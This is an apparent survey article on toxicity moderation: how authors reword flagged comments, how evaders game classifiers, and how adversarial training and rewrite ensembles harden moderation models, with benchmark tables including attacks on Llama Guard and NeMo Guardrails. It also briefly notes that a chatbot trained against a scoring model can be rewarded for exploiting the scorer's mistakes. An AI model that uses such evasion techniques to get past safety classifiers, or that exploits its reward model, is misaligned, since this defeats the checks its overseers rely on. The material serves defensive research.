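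The large-scale evidence on rewording suggestions comes from scientific peer review, where nobody has to get past a filter. In an experiment in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an AI system gave optional suggestions on 18,946 review reports, and reviewers revised 5,031 (27%) of those reports. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) found that reviewers who made changes mostly elaborated on or clarified what they had written, without changing the substance.

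### Messages before, after or not at all

Platforms often hide offensive posts without telling anyone. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users in each. In the second, the platform hid posts and comments that Perspective scored at 0.70 or above. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but users wrote as much offensive content as before.

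Grüning and Katsaros conclude that platforms should combine filtering with feedback to authors. Their trials support this only indirectly, because they randomised whose newsfeed was filtered. They show that people who see less abuse don't write less of it, but they didn't test how authors react when a platform hides their own posts. An earlier study of Facebook, which they cite, gives more direct evidence. When Facebook removed a comment and notified its author, the author became less likely to post similar comments, but hiding the comment silently had no significant effect. The notice always came with the removal, so either could have caused the change.

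The timing of a message may matter too. Celadin (2024) showed 4,081 people one of several general messages, such as ones encouraging empathy or deliberation, as they entered a simulated social network. None significantly changed how people engaged with harmful posts. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) instead intervened after people had posted. They invited people who had recently posted toxic content on Reddit to talk to a chatbot about it, in an experiment with 893 participants, and found no significant change in their behaviour over the following month. Twitter's prompt, which appeared at the moment of posting, had a small effect. But a general reminder of the rules can work on newcomers. According to *The Language of Approval* (2025), first-time commenters in Reddit's science community followed the rules about 8 percentage points more often when a comment at the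 top of the discussion listed them.

### Gaming and improvement

Strategic classification is the part of machine learning theory that studies how people adapt to a classifier because its decision matters to them. It distinguishes gaming, which changes the decision but not the quality the classifier is supposed to measure, from improvement, which changes both. For example, a student can get a better grade by copying, which is gaming, or by studying, which is improvement. When a comment has been correctly flagged, gaming produces an adversarial example and improvement produces a counterfactual edit.

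Suppose the author of "Your argument is stupid" can work on two features of the comment: its word choice and its point. Working on the words means looking for a milder-scoring synonym, which leaves the comment as rude as before. Working on the point means replacing the insult with an actual objection. The toy classifier's sum is 2.0 and has to fall below 1.39 to get under the threshold of 0.8, a drop of 0.61. Let each minute spent on words lower the sum by 1.2 and each minute spent on the point lower it by 0.4. If the author spends *w* minutes on words and *p* minutes on the point, the quickest way to get the comment through is to minimise

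*w* + *p*, subject to 1.2*w* + 0.4*p* ≥ 0.61.

An author can get a comment to appear by spending half a minute changing its words, while an objection would take a minute and a half. Combining the two would also take longer than changing words alone. So when a filter responds mainly to word choice, even authors who have no bad intentions and only want their comment to appear will change the words.

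The platform can change whether gaming the classifier or improving the text is quicker, either by hardening the classifier or by choosing what to disclose. Hardening reduces the effect of swapping in a synonym. If a minute spent on words lowered the sum by only 0.3, gaming would take two minutes and writing an objection would be quicker. As for disclosure, underlining "stupid" speeds up gaming because the author no longer has to find the word. Explaining that the forum welcomes objections to an argument, with an example, speeds up improvement, but in this case the explanation would have to more than triple what an author achieves per minute before improvement became the quicker route.

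Real authors care about more than speed. Someone who wants a reply may prefer the objection even if it takes longer, and many of the edits on Twitter were real improvements. An evader wants the insult to survive, so easier ways to improve the draft won't tempt them. Making the classifier harder to game can at best persuade them to give up. Twitter's users also had little reason to disguise their drafts, since they could all send the reply as written. A platform that blocks flagged drafts gives authors a stronger reason, so its share of disguised edits could well be higher than 18%.

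### How much to disclose

Wrong flags are a good reason to tell authors more. Someone who was flagged for their dialect or slang has nothing to improve, but a general prompt may leave them thinking they were rude. If the platform underlines the words that raised the score, they can see what happened and dispute it. Of the people who tried ConvoWizard, 62% said false alarms were a common problem, and 49% named more transparency as one of the most important improvements. Chang and colleagues add that even a model without errors could lead to "tone policing", in which people from marginalised groups feel pressed to soften legitimate disagreement. A suggested rewrite adds to that pressure unless the author can easily refuse it and say why.

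Wikipedia's Tone Check asks editors to reconsider promotional wording. The plan for its randomised test, posted on Wikimedia's public project tracker, Phabricator, includes counting the editors who decline to revise and mark the prompt as irrelevant. This count gives a direct, though partial, measure of wrong flags. Wikimedia has since finished the test and turned Tone Check on by default at partner wikis.

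Authors also have some right to know when their posts are removed or demoted. Grüning and Katsaros note that the European Union's Digital Services Act obliges large platforms to notify them. Explanations seem to help the people who receive them. Katsaros and colleagues cite research in which Reddit users who got a reason for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) reports that bystanders' own removal rate stayed the same, so explanations don't seem to teach them. Fewer removals could reflect either better behaviour or better disguise, though.

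Evaders already learn by trial and error, as supporters of disclosure can also point out, but how much they learn depends on the number of trials and what each one reveals. An outsider can't use the attack program TREPAT without numerical scores, and a public tool with a live score would supply them. If the tool refreshed every five seconds, as ConvoWizard does, an evader could get the 50 scores that TREPAT was allowed per text in just over four minutes, without posting anything that a moderator might notice. Evaders also copy one another. The WIRED report describes users who learned which words trigger a filter and then respelled them or invented substitutes. Chang and colleagues warn that some trolls might use the tool in reverse, writing until the warning appears.

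The two sides are partly discussing different stages of moderation. Authors receive the reason for a removal once, after the decision, and can use it in an appeal, whereas they can check a live score before the decision as often as they like. A platform can therefore fully explain its decisions, including which words were responsible, without showing numerical scores while authors write. Before they post, naming the rule and giving an example of acceptable criticism helps honest authors the most relative to the information it reveals.

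### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Several of these systems came with protections against misuse. The experiments compared what people did with and without the tool, but didn't isolate the effect of any single protection, so the evidence that each one works is indirect.

**Limits on repeated tries.** OpenWeb let users edit each comment only once, to deter gaming, and let publishers suspend people who repeatedly tried to post a rejected comment. *Posting Content and Comments*, design advice from ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against hate, recommends a delay before the next try. These limits hamper attack programs by reducing their query budget, but they do less against people, who can disguise a swear word in one try. About a quarter of the OpenWeb users who edited their comments did something of the kind despite the limit. Another 18% of users reposted the comment after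 refreshing the page or as a reply elsewhere, although WIRED's report suggests that some of them had mistaken the warning for a block. A limit has to apply across the account and recognise near-copies, or users can get around it by opening a new comment box. Chang and colleagues instead restricted access to people with an established history on the forum. That would suit a small community better than a large platform with many new users.

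Telling writers only whether a draft passes makes it harder for them to work out which words matter. The toy classifier scores "Your stupid argument is stupid" at 0.99, and deleting one "stupid" lowers the score to 0.88. An evader who sees the scores can infer that the word is important. Someone who sees only "flagged" learns nothing from the deletion, because the comment stays above the threshold. This protection is limited because an evader can still keep changing the draft until it passes. The ConvoWizard user had only a colour as feedback and was still able to reword a reply until the orange disappeared.

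The platform can check the revision with a second classifier that played no part in the feedback. This should catch more rude synonyms than misspellings, because misspellings more often fool both models. A model that reads the draft and the revision side by side should do better, because a respelled insult is easy to recognise next to the original. But the platform then has to process text that the user decided not to publish. Twitter withheld unsent drafts from its outside raters for privacy reasons. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes running the model on the user's device to keep drafts private, but an evader could then study the model's weights and query it without limit.

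Moderators could review edited comments that score just below the threshold. Many attack texts should fall there, because attack programs stop as soon as the decision changes. If moderators reviewed every edited comment between 0.6 and 0.8, they would see "Your argument is daft", at 0.67, but not "Your argument is childish", at 0.33. Anyone with a live score could also keep editing until the comment left that band. Checking a random sample of lower-scoring edits would show how much the band misses. OpenWeb sent some edited comments to moderators, but its figures don't show how well this worked. It reported that 54% of edits made the comment "immediately permissible", but that category included comments awaiting review, some of which the moderators may have rejected.

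A platform could test any of these safeguards by randomly assigning users to a version with or without it, then having raters compare each draft with what the user finally posted, as Katsaros and colleagues did for 100 edits. Suppose 18% of edits are disguises in one group and 23% in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the platform would need about 1,000 edits per group, or about 4,500 prompts per group at Twitter's rate of revision.

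## Training a moderation model on adversarial examples

Limiting retries slows an evader down, but wording that gets past the classifier still works for anyone who finds it. Adversarial training is meant to remove the weakness by training the classifier on texts that fooled it, paired with their correct labels.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the classifier's average loss, or error, small. Adversarial training, which came from image recognition, counts only the worst loss among a text's permitted alterations:

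min_θ E_(*x*,*y*)∼*D* [ max_*x′*∈*C*(*x*) *L*(θ, *x′*, *y*) ].

*L*(θ, *x′*, *y*) is the loss of a classifier with weights θ on the altered text *x′*, measured against *y*, the true label of the original. The max represents the attacker, who chooses the alteration in *C*(*x*) with the highest loss. E is the average over texts and labels drawn from *D*, which represents the kind of posts the platform receives. In practice, trainers average over the training set. The min represents the defender, who chooses the weights that make this average as small as possible.

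For a rude comment, a common loss is −ln of the rudeness score. The toy classifier has a loss of 0.1 on "Your argument is stupid", 0.4 on the version with "daft" and 1.1 on the one with "childish". If these are the only permitted versions, the "childish" one has the highest loss and is used for training. One training step of size 0.5 raises the weight of each of its four words by 0.33, and its score goes from 0.33 to 0.65. But the polite comment "Your argument is mistaken" contains three of the same words, so its score also rises, from 0.31 to 0.55. Training on polite comments lowers the weights of the shared words again and leaves most of the increase with "childish", which is why trainers usually keep the unaltered texts in the training data.

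Taking the maximum loss over *C*(*x*) also makes wrong labels more harmful. If *C*(*x*) includes "Your argument is mistaken" with the old label, that sentence has a loss of 1.2, the highest of the four, so training uses it instead of the real insults. The better a classifier recognises a polite rewording, the higher the loss when that rewording is labelled rude.

No attack finds the true maximum. TextFooler, for example, stops as soon as the decision changes. Adversarial training on text therefore only approximates the formula, and worse alterations may remain.

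### Three ways to train

The simplest procedure is to attack the classifier once, add the successful texts to the training data and retrain. A team can check this fixed set by hand, share it and reuse it. But the texts were chosen to fool the old weights, so they may miss weaknesses in the retrained model. After the toy classifier has learned about "daft", an attacker can still find that "childish", which isn't in the set, gets past it.

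The second procedure regenerates the examples against the current model, usually once per epoch, or pass through the training data. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, minimise

*L*(θ, *x*, *y*) + α *L*(θ, *x′*, *y*),

with α set to 1, so that the original and the altered text count equally. They train for one epoch on unaltered texts and three with adversarial examples. Image researchers make new examples for every small batch of training data, but attacks on text need other neural networks for their constraints, and these compete with the classifier for memory. Yoo and Qi therefore run the whole attack before each epoch.

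The third procedure skips the search for real words. The trainer instead shifts the numbers that represent each token, in the direction that increases the loss. The one-step version is

Δ = ε × sign(∇*J*),

where ∇*J* is the gradient of the loss and ε limits the size of the shift. *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025), which describes a detector of Bengali hate speech, uses this method in every other epoch with ε at 0.1. It took half as long as projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step and pulls the result back if it moves too far.

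The best-known version for language models is *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), which takes several steps and updates the model with the gradients from all of them. It raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, from 78.3 to 79.4, and the larger RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. The method is still in use, but the extra steps require a lot of computation. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports using FreeLB on a small model but replacing it on a larger one with a method that needed less computation and gave the same consistency.

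The GLUE scores show that FreeLB makes a model more accurate on ordinary text, but not that it makes the model harder to fool. The shifted numbers usually correspond to a point between words, and a small region around "stupid" may contain no other word. If so, an attacker who substitutes "childish" moves the input outside the region that the model has learned to handle. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, tested a later embedding method on a BERT rumour detector. The method lowered the success rates of four attacks by less than 3 points at best, while training on real altered texts lowered them by 4 to 12 points.

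Some projects combine the procedures. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) compares paraphrases written in advance with shifts that the trainer recomputes as the classifier changes. It retrains only the last part of the model, so either method takes much less compute.

### The choices, in order

The first choice is the attack, which should make the same kinds of changes that evaders make. A team that mostly sees disguised swear words needs misspellings, and one that mostly sees euphemisms needs word or phrase replacements. Yoo and Qi compared two sources of replacements by training one set of models on synonyms from a counter-fitted embedding and another on words predicted by a masked language model. The synonyms could improve accuracy on unaltered text, while the masked language model's words tended to lower it. Wrong labels probably explain part of this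 difference, because masked language models also predict opposites, which can change a text's meaning while its label stays the same.

A team must then choose what share of the training data to attack. Yoo and Qi attacked 20% of the training texts in each epoch and found that using fewer adversarial examples often gave better results. The right share varies by task, so a team has to try several and compare them on held-out data that includes unaltered texts.

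The third choice is how often to regenerate the adversarial examples. Once per epoch is a reasonable default when the attack takes little compute. If the attack takes a lot of compute, or people must check its output, a team may have to use a fixed set and renew it when the model changes. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which covers short phrases that an attacker can insert into any text, describes a loop that makes new phrases after each round of training, with an option to keep or drop the original data in later rounds. A team training a moderation model should keep the original data, since most posts are unaltered.

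The next step is to filter out examples with wrong labels, which regeneration makes harder. People can rate a sample from each epoch but not every example, so the filter has to be largely automatic. The rating procedure described earlier can at least measure how many wrong labels the filter misses.

Finally, the team has to decide whether to alter harmless texts too. Suppose 4% of toxic comments and 4% of harmless ones contain odd spellings, so an odd spelling is no evidence of toxicity. If the team adds misspelled copies of toxic comments until 40% of the toxic class has odd spellings, a naive Bayes filter gives an odd spelling a weight of ln(0.40/0.04) = 2.3. If the toy classifier adds that weight to its sum for "Your argument is mistaken" when "your" is spelled "ur", the score rises from 0.31 to 0.82, which is enough for a flag. If the team misspells harmless comments at the same rate,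 the weight returns to 0. Larger models learn less transparently, but they can pick up the same imbalance.

Newer moderation systems build this balance in. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes a system that looks for misleading advertisements. A language model writes both harmless cases that look misleading and misleading cases that look harmless, and is instructed to include only cases that are plausible for the advertisement in question.

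### What the attacks cost

The cost depends on the attack, the length of the texts and the number of epochs. On short texts, DeepWordBug took 0.15 seconds per example and TextFooler 0.7, according to Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. For 10,000 comments, that gives:

| Attack | One epoch | Four epochs |
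|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, 0.15 seconds each | 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes | 6,000 seconds, or 1 hour 40 minutes |
| TextFooler, 0.7 seconds each | 7,000 seconds, or 1 hour 57 minutes | 28,000 seconds, or 7 hours 47 minutes |

Attacking only a fifth of the comments cuts the longest computing time to about an hour and a half, which is not a major obstacle for a team with short comments and a small classifier.

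Long texts take longer to attack. On full-length film reviews, Yoo and Qi measured about 17 seconds per review for TextFooler. At that rate, attacking 10,000 reviews in each of four epochs would take about eight days. Their own attack, A2T, needs about 6 seconds per review. It ranks the words with a single gradient calculation instead of one query per word, which alone roughly halves the time, and checks sentence similarity with a smaller model. Attacks also take longer as training makes the model harder to fool, because a failed attack works through the whole text before stopping.

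### TaeBench

*TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025), from Amazon, is the most complete test of adversarial training on toxicity. The researchers ran 25 attacks on three small toxicity classifiers. Twenty were variants of one program, ToxicTrap, and the others included TextFooler, PWWS, DeepWordBug and A2T. The attacks altered offensive tweets and toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, producing 936,742 texts that the classifiers labelled harmless.

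Many of the adversarial examples weren't valid. One attack changed "an imbecile" to "an knucklehead", which is still an insult, but another changed "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks". The researchers ran the texts through four automatic filters, and after each filter people rated a random sample of 200.

| Filter | Texts left | Toxic, according to people | Natural, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
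| None | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Exact duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Grammar checker | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Classifier trained to recognise natural text | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Two models that must both call the text toxic | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

About 28% of the texts passed all the filters. Only the last filter made the labels more accurate. It combines Mistral 7B, a small language model that was right 76% of the time in this role, with a toxicity classifier that the researchers fine-tuned on about 2,600 hand-labelled examples. The grammar and naturalness filters discarded 73,000 distinct texts, though a toxicity model doesn't need fluent training examples.

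The last filter was also wasteful. By the human ratings, about 353,000 toxic texts entered it and about 249,000 passed, so roughly three quarters of the 137,000 texts it discarded had correct labels. Losing them matters little when a program can make more, except that the texts two toxicity models fail to recognise are likely to include the hardest ones, which a defender most wants. About 6% of the final set, or 15,000 texts, still has the wrong label, though this estimate comes from samples of 200 and the true share could easily be 3% or 9%.

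The rater guidelines define "toxic" broadly, and even a non-explicit question about sex counts as toxic. A platform with narrower rules would have to relabel the set before training on it.

Zhu and colleagues then tried part of the set on four moderation systems that the attacks had never queried: Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier; OpenAI's moderation service; the first version of Llama Guard; and NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's software for steering a language model, used here with GPT-3.5. All four versions are now old. The table shows how many toxic texts each system missed before and after the texts were altered. The last column covers harmless comments that the researchers altered to look toxic to one of the small classifiers.

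| System | Comments missed, unaltered | Comments missed, altered | Tweets missed, unaltered | Tweets missed, altered | Altered harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9.1% | 36.2% | 17.8% | 36.1% | 81.3% |
| OpenAI moderation | 24.1% | 21.7% | 24.9% | 36.4% | 33.4% |
| Llama Guard | 43.8% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails | not reported | 8.9% | not reported | 7.3% | 60.3% |

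The paper defines the attack success rate as the share of altered texts that a model misses, and it highlights Llama Guard's rate of 77%. But Llama Guard missed 44% of the comments before anyone altered them, so the attacks can account for only about 33 percentage points. The attacks had no visible effect on how OpenAI's service handled the Wikipedia comments. NeMo Guardrails caught the most altered insults, but it also flagged 60% of the altered harmless comments, which suggests that it was more likely to flag any comment.

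To build the first training set, the researchers added nearly 198,000 of the filtered texts to about 1.5 million ordinary Wikipedia comments. For comparison, they built a second set with the same number of unfiltered texts instead. In a third, they also included about 1,500 altered harmless comments, and in a fourth, they repeated those comments until they balanced the altered toxic ones. They trained two detectors on each set, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and Detoxify. F1, measured here on unaltered text, combines missed toxic comments and false flags into one score.

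| Detector and added texts | F1 on unaltered comments | Altered toxic texts missed | Altered harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, none | 81.4% | 75.0% | 56.4% |
| DistilBERT, unfiltered | 79.2% | 16.6% | 76.3% |
| DistilBERT, filtered | 80.4% | 14.6% | 75.1% |
| DistilBERT, filtered plus harmless | 81.9% | 12.7% | 65.5% |
| DistilBERT, balanced | 82.0% | 16.3% | 53.0% |
| Detoxify, none | 84.0% | 54.3% | 1.6% |
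| Detoxify, unfiltered | 82.6% | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| Detoxify, filtered | 82.8% | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| Detoxify, filtered plus harmless | 83.0% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| Detoxify, balanced | 82.4% | 22.9% | 4.0% |

Training only on altered toxic texts made both detectors much better at catching such texts, but also much more likely to flag altered harmless ones. Training on a balanced mix of the two avoided nearly all of these extra false positives and kept most of the improvement in detection. Filtering had a much smaller effect. It improved DistilBERT by one or two points on each measure and made almost no difference to Detoxify, perhaps because 88% of the unfiltered labels were already correct.

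The direction of the changes in Detoxify's false-flag rate is clear enough, but the exact rates are uncertain. The paper says the rates come from the 1,575 altered Wikipedia comments in the test set, but two of the five percentages are impossible with that number. All five are possible with 126, the number of altered harmless tweets. If the rates come from those tweets, Detoxify wrongly flagged 2 of them before adversarial training, 29 after training on the filtered toxic texts and 5 after balanced training.

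Altered harmless texts are also hard to get. The attacks on harmless comments and tweets yielded 102,667 texts, of which the filters kept 4,193. The last filter kept only texts that the toxicity models labelled harmless, about a tenth of the 40,386 that reached it. Either the alterations had often introduced real insults or the models were making the same mistake as the classifier under attack, and the paper reports no human ratings to show which. The 20 ToxicTrap attacks also took longer on the harmless Wikipedia comments, at 406 hours compared with 30 for the toxic ones, which are far fewer.

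The test by Zhu and colleagues supports the claim that the training protects against the same 25 attacks when they are applied to new comments, but not the paper's broader conclusion that it protects against unseen attacks. The attacks had also searched for weaknesses only in the three original classifiers, not in the hardened ones. A new search against a hardened detector could find wording that none of the stored examples contain.

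### Teaching the difference with counterfactual edits

Adversarial examples teach a model which changes don't matter. Counterfactual edits teach it which ones do. Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Disarming Strategic Text*, a workshop paper from Microsoft, generate them in three steps:

1. Several language models mark the words that break the rule, and the program keeps the passages on which they agree.
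2. A language model rewrites only those words so that the text complies with the platform's policy.
3. The program classifies the rewritten text again and keeps it only if the label has really changed.

This method could change "Your argument is stupid" to "Your argument is mistaken" and add the new comment to the training data, labeled as not rude. The two comments differ in only one word, so the classifier can't use "your" or "argument" to tell them apart and has to learn from "stupid". Polite comments provided the same correction in the toy training step, but this method targets the specific words that the classifier would otherwise wrongly associate with rudeness.

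On advertisements and toxic comments, the method improved the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 6.3 points. This measure does not depend on the platform's threshold and rises when a classifier ranks violating texts above compliant ones. Meisheri and colleagues also report better resistance to words that trigger wrong decisions. The most effective share of added texts differed by task, in line with Yoo and Qi's finding that adding more does not always help.

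If the model that checks the rewrites in the third step wrongly classifies "childish" as harmless, it will accept "Your argument is childish" as a compliant version, and the classifier will learn that mistake. Wrong labels in an adversarial training set lead to false flags, while this kind of error in a counterfactual set leads to missed insults, so each set needs its own sample of human ratings.

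### Adding rewrites and more classifiers

Chai and colleagues treat adversarial training as only one part of a defence. Their system, ARHOCD, has an open language model rephrase each incoming post several times, then scores the original and the rewrites with five classifiers related to BERT. Wording chosen to evade detection may fool one classifier, but the rewrites probably won't preserve it exactly, so most of the other scores should still be right.

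For a single classifier and *N* rewrites, they derive a lower limit on the chance of a correct decision:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / [(*N* + 1) δ²],

where σ² is the variance of the scores and δ is the distance between their expected value and the threshold. If both σ and δ are 0.2, four rewrites guarantee 80% and nine guarantee 90%. This assumes that the scores vary independently and that their expected value is on the correct side of the threshold. Both assumptions can fail. The same classifier scores every rewrite, and if it has never learned that some euphemism is an insult, it may get all of them wrong together.

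ARHOCD also learns how much weight to give each score. It starts by giving less weight to rewrites on which the classifiers disagree and to classifiers whose scores vary a lot between rewrites, then adjusts these weights using labelled data. Training alternates between the classifiers and the weights, holding one fixed while updating the other. Each is trained on a separate set of texts that includes adversarial examples. If they shared a set, the weights would reflect how well each classifier had memorised its training examples.

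The researchers tested parts of the design on 6,425 tweets about news events, some of them rumours. The table gives the success rates of four attacks: DeepWordBug, which misspells words; a stricter version of TextFooler; TREPAT, which rephrases text; and ExplainDrive, which uses explanation software to find influential words and then alters their letters or replaces the whole word.

| Defence | DeepWordBug | Strict TextFooler | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
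|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without hardening | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| BERT with adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| BERT with training on shifted embeddings | 56.3% | 57.1% | 43.6% | 72.1% |
| BERT, scores averaged over rewrites | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Five classifiers, scores averaged over rewrites | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

Averaging over rewrites helped far more than adversarial training did. The complete system had a robust accuracy of 85.6% against a mixture of the first three attacks, which the training had included, and 82.9% against ExplainDrive, which it hadn't. Without adversarial training, the system was already fairly robust, at 81.7% and 79.3%, so the training added about four points against the familiar attacks and nearly as many against the new one. Replacing the five classifiers with BERT alone lowered robust accuracy against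 ExplainDrive to 65.1%.

For every comment, a platform would generate nine rewrites with a language model and then run five classifiers on all ten versions, making 50 classifications. Chai and colleagues consider this much computation practical. They also offer a version that retrains only the weights, which takes less computation but is less robust than retraining everything. A large platform would more likely use the full procedure only for doubtful cases.

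### Training against several attacks at once

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested how well training against one kind of attack protects against other kinds. They tested models that find passages for a search engine, sort the results, or score a chatbot's answers during its training, but not moderation classifiers. Like a toxicity classifier, each of these models gives a text a score that someone may want to manipulate.

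In most of their training methods, an altered text costs the model a penalty only if it scores higher than the original:

max(0, *s*(*x′*) − *s*(*x*))²,

where *s* is the score. For moderation the sign would change, since an evader wants a lower toxicity score. The penalty suits a model whose scores matter as well as its decisions, but it still relies on *x′* having kept its meaning.

The table gives attack success rates against the model that ranks search results. The first three attacks edit an irrelevant passage until it ranks first. The last inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the passage's score goes up.

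| Training | Typos and word swaps | HotFlip | Masked language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| Typos and word swaps | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% |
| HotFlip | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% |
| Shifted embeddings (PGD) | 91.1% | 97.6% | 94.9% | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Paraphrases | 95.9% | 98.3% | 94.5% | 21.1% |
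| Combined, without paraphrases | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.3% |

Success rates this high are partly due to the number of attempts allowed, which was up to 256 altered texts per step for 512 steps, or about 131,000 in all. The average number of steps needed is more informative. HotFlip needed 62 against the ordinary model and 151 against the one with combined training, a difference that would matter to an attacker limited to 50 queries.

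Training on edits to words and letters gave some protection against other edits of that kind, but no useful protection against inserted text. Training on inserted text almost eliminated successful attacks of that type but left the model slightly easier to fool with edits. Spammers have padded their messages with innocent text for more than twenty years, and a moderation team that trains only on synonyms and misspellings shouldn't expect protection against this tactic. Training on paraphrases, which are easy to generate with a language model, gave little protection against any of these attacks. Unless paraphrases are selected because they fool the model, most are examples it already classifies correctly, so training on them changes little.

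Combined training was usually the best method or close to it, and it had little effect on performance on ordinary data. The search models improved slightly, while the model that scores chatbot answers fell from 63.3% to 62.9%. Tamber and colleagues also used that kind of scoring model to train a chatbot, a process that can reward the chatbot for exploiting scoring mistakes. In one comparison, a language model judge preferred the chatbot trained with a hardened scorer in 46% of cases and the one trained with an ordinary scorer in 40%.

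### How training goes wrong

Lower accuracy on clean text is the easiest failure to detect, if someone tests for it. In TaeBench, training on unfiltered adversarial examples lowered DistilBERT's F1 on ordinary comments by two points. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that training on DeepWordBug's misspellings lowered accuracy on offensive tweets from 81.0% to 77.1%, although they call such effects negligible. On a platform with a million posts a day and similar error rates, that drop would mean about 39,000 more wrong decisions daily, most of them about posts that nobody had tried to disguise. Possible causes are wrong labels, too large a share of altered texts in the training data, or a penalty so strong that the model stops responding to words that are necessary for correct classification.

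An increase in false flags on dialect is harder to see. African American English and other dialects have spellings and word forms that are rare in most training data, and attacks produce rare forms too. A model that learns to flag the forms found in attacks may also flag those found in dialect. TaeBench gives no separate figures for dialect, and Chai and colleagues list fairness among the things they did not consider, so the size of the problem is unknown. But the jump in false flags on altered harmless texts shows that a model can learn to flag rare forms even when the text is harmless. Overall accuracy may barely change. If 2% of posts are harmless posts in a dialect and the share of these that the model flags rises from 10% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points. A team can detect the increase only by scoring unaltered posts in that dialect separately, before and after training.

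The third failure is testing a model with the same attack used to train it. Good results can look like success, but they mainly show that the training ran properly. Morris and colleagues built adversarial training into their attack library, TextAttack, and describe the resulting models as potentially much more robust against the attack used in training. Yoo and Qi call such gains "hardly surprising".

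Tests on stored adversarial examples overstate a model's robustness even more. BERT classifiers trained with A2T correctly classified over 70% of a set of film and Yelp reviews. An ordinary BERT scored 0% on the same set because it contained only reviews that had fooled that model. An evader would search for new examples that fool the new model rather than resend the old ones, so a better measure is the success rate of an attack run after training, by a method the training didn't use.

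## Whether the protection carries over to new attacks and to people

In their experiments on hardening, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained classifiers on one attack and tested them with another. They gave DistilBERT one epoch of ordinary texts and four of adversarial examples, then attacked the finished classifiers afresh. One classifier learned from DeepWordBug's misspellings and another from TextFooler's synonyms. The test attacks were TextFooler itself and PWWS, which takes its synonyms from a different source and played no part in the training. These are the results on offensive tweets:

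| Training | Accuracy on unaltered tweets | Withstood TextFooler | Withstood PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.04% | 11.56% | 18.45% |
| DeepWordBug | 77.11% | 19.2% | 28.01% |
| TextFooler | 78.47% | 43.21% | 44.95% |

The paper calls the last two columns robust accuracy, but the percentages must be out of the tweets that the classifier got right before the attack, because only that total gives whole numbers of tweets. They therefore equal 100% minus the attack success rate. As a share of all 1,324 tweets, robust accuracy against TextFooler was 9.4% after ordinary training, 14.8% after training with DeepWordBug and 33.9% after training with TextFooler.

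Training on TextFooler protected about as well against PWWS as against TextFooler, so the classifier had learned something about synonyms in general. Training on misspellings gave about a quarter of that protection against TextFooler and a third against PWWS, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered tweets more. The two kinds of training ranked the same way on film reviews and news stories. Misspellings still gave less protection after training for 20 epochs instead of five, which quadrupled the number of misspelled examples.

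Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to where the examples lie in the classifier's last layer. TextFooler's versions of offensive tweets scored twice as high as DeepWordBug's on a measure of spread, which suggests that DeepWordBug's misspellings missed many of the classifier's weak spots. But the measure adds up distances instead of averaging them, so an attack that succeeds more often gets a higher score even if its examples are no more varied.

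The paper calls synonym attacks "realistic" and misspellings "unrealistic", partly because a spelling corrector removed 87% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7% of TextFooler's. These labels describe how the text reads rather than what evaders do, and many people who disguised a word on Twitter and OpenWeb respelled it. The study shows how far protection against one attack program carries over to another, but not whether it carries over to people, because no person attacked any of the classifiers.

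*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the ToxicTrap attacks used in TaeBench, reports that adversarial training made a toxicity detector more robust even against attacks it had not trained on. The same limit applies to this result, because those attacks were also generated by programs.

Choosing a different model is no substitute for such training. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), an attack based on BERT-Attack succeeded on 68% of texts against a BERT classifier and 33% against a RoBERTa classifier, both trained on Jigsaw's comments. The paper attributes the difference to the architecture, but most of it disappeared when both models were trained on another dataset, ToxiGen, where the rates were 69% and 61%.

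### Misspellings that people actually write

DeepWordBug's misspellings may be a poor guide even to other misspellings. *Perturbations in the Wild* used several programs to generate every misspelling they could of offensive words, then searched for the results in real comments. None of DeepWordBug's 31 misspellings of five common swear words had been used by 50 or more people on Reddit. About 0.27% of its roughly 19,000 misspellings of a longer list of words appeared in 34 million comments on news sites. The corresponding figures for TextBugger, a program designed to imitate human typos, were 52% and 7%.

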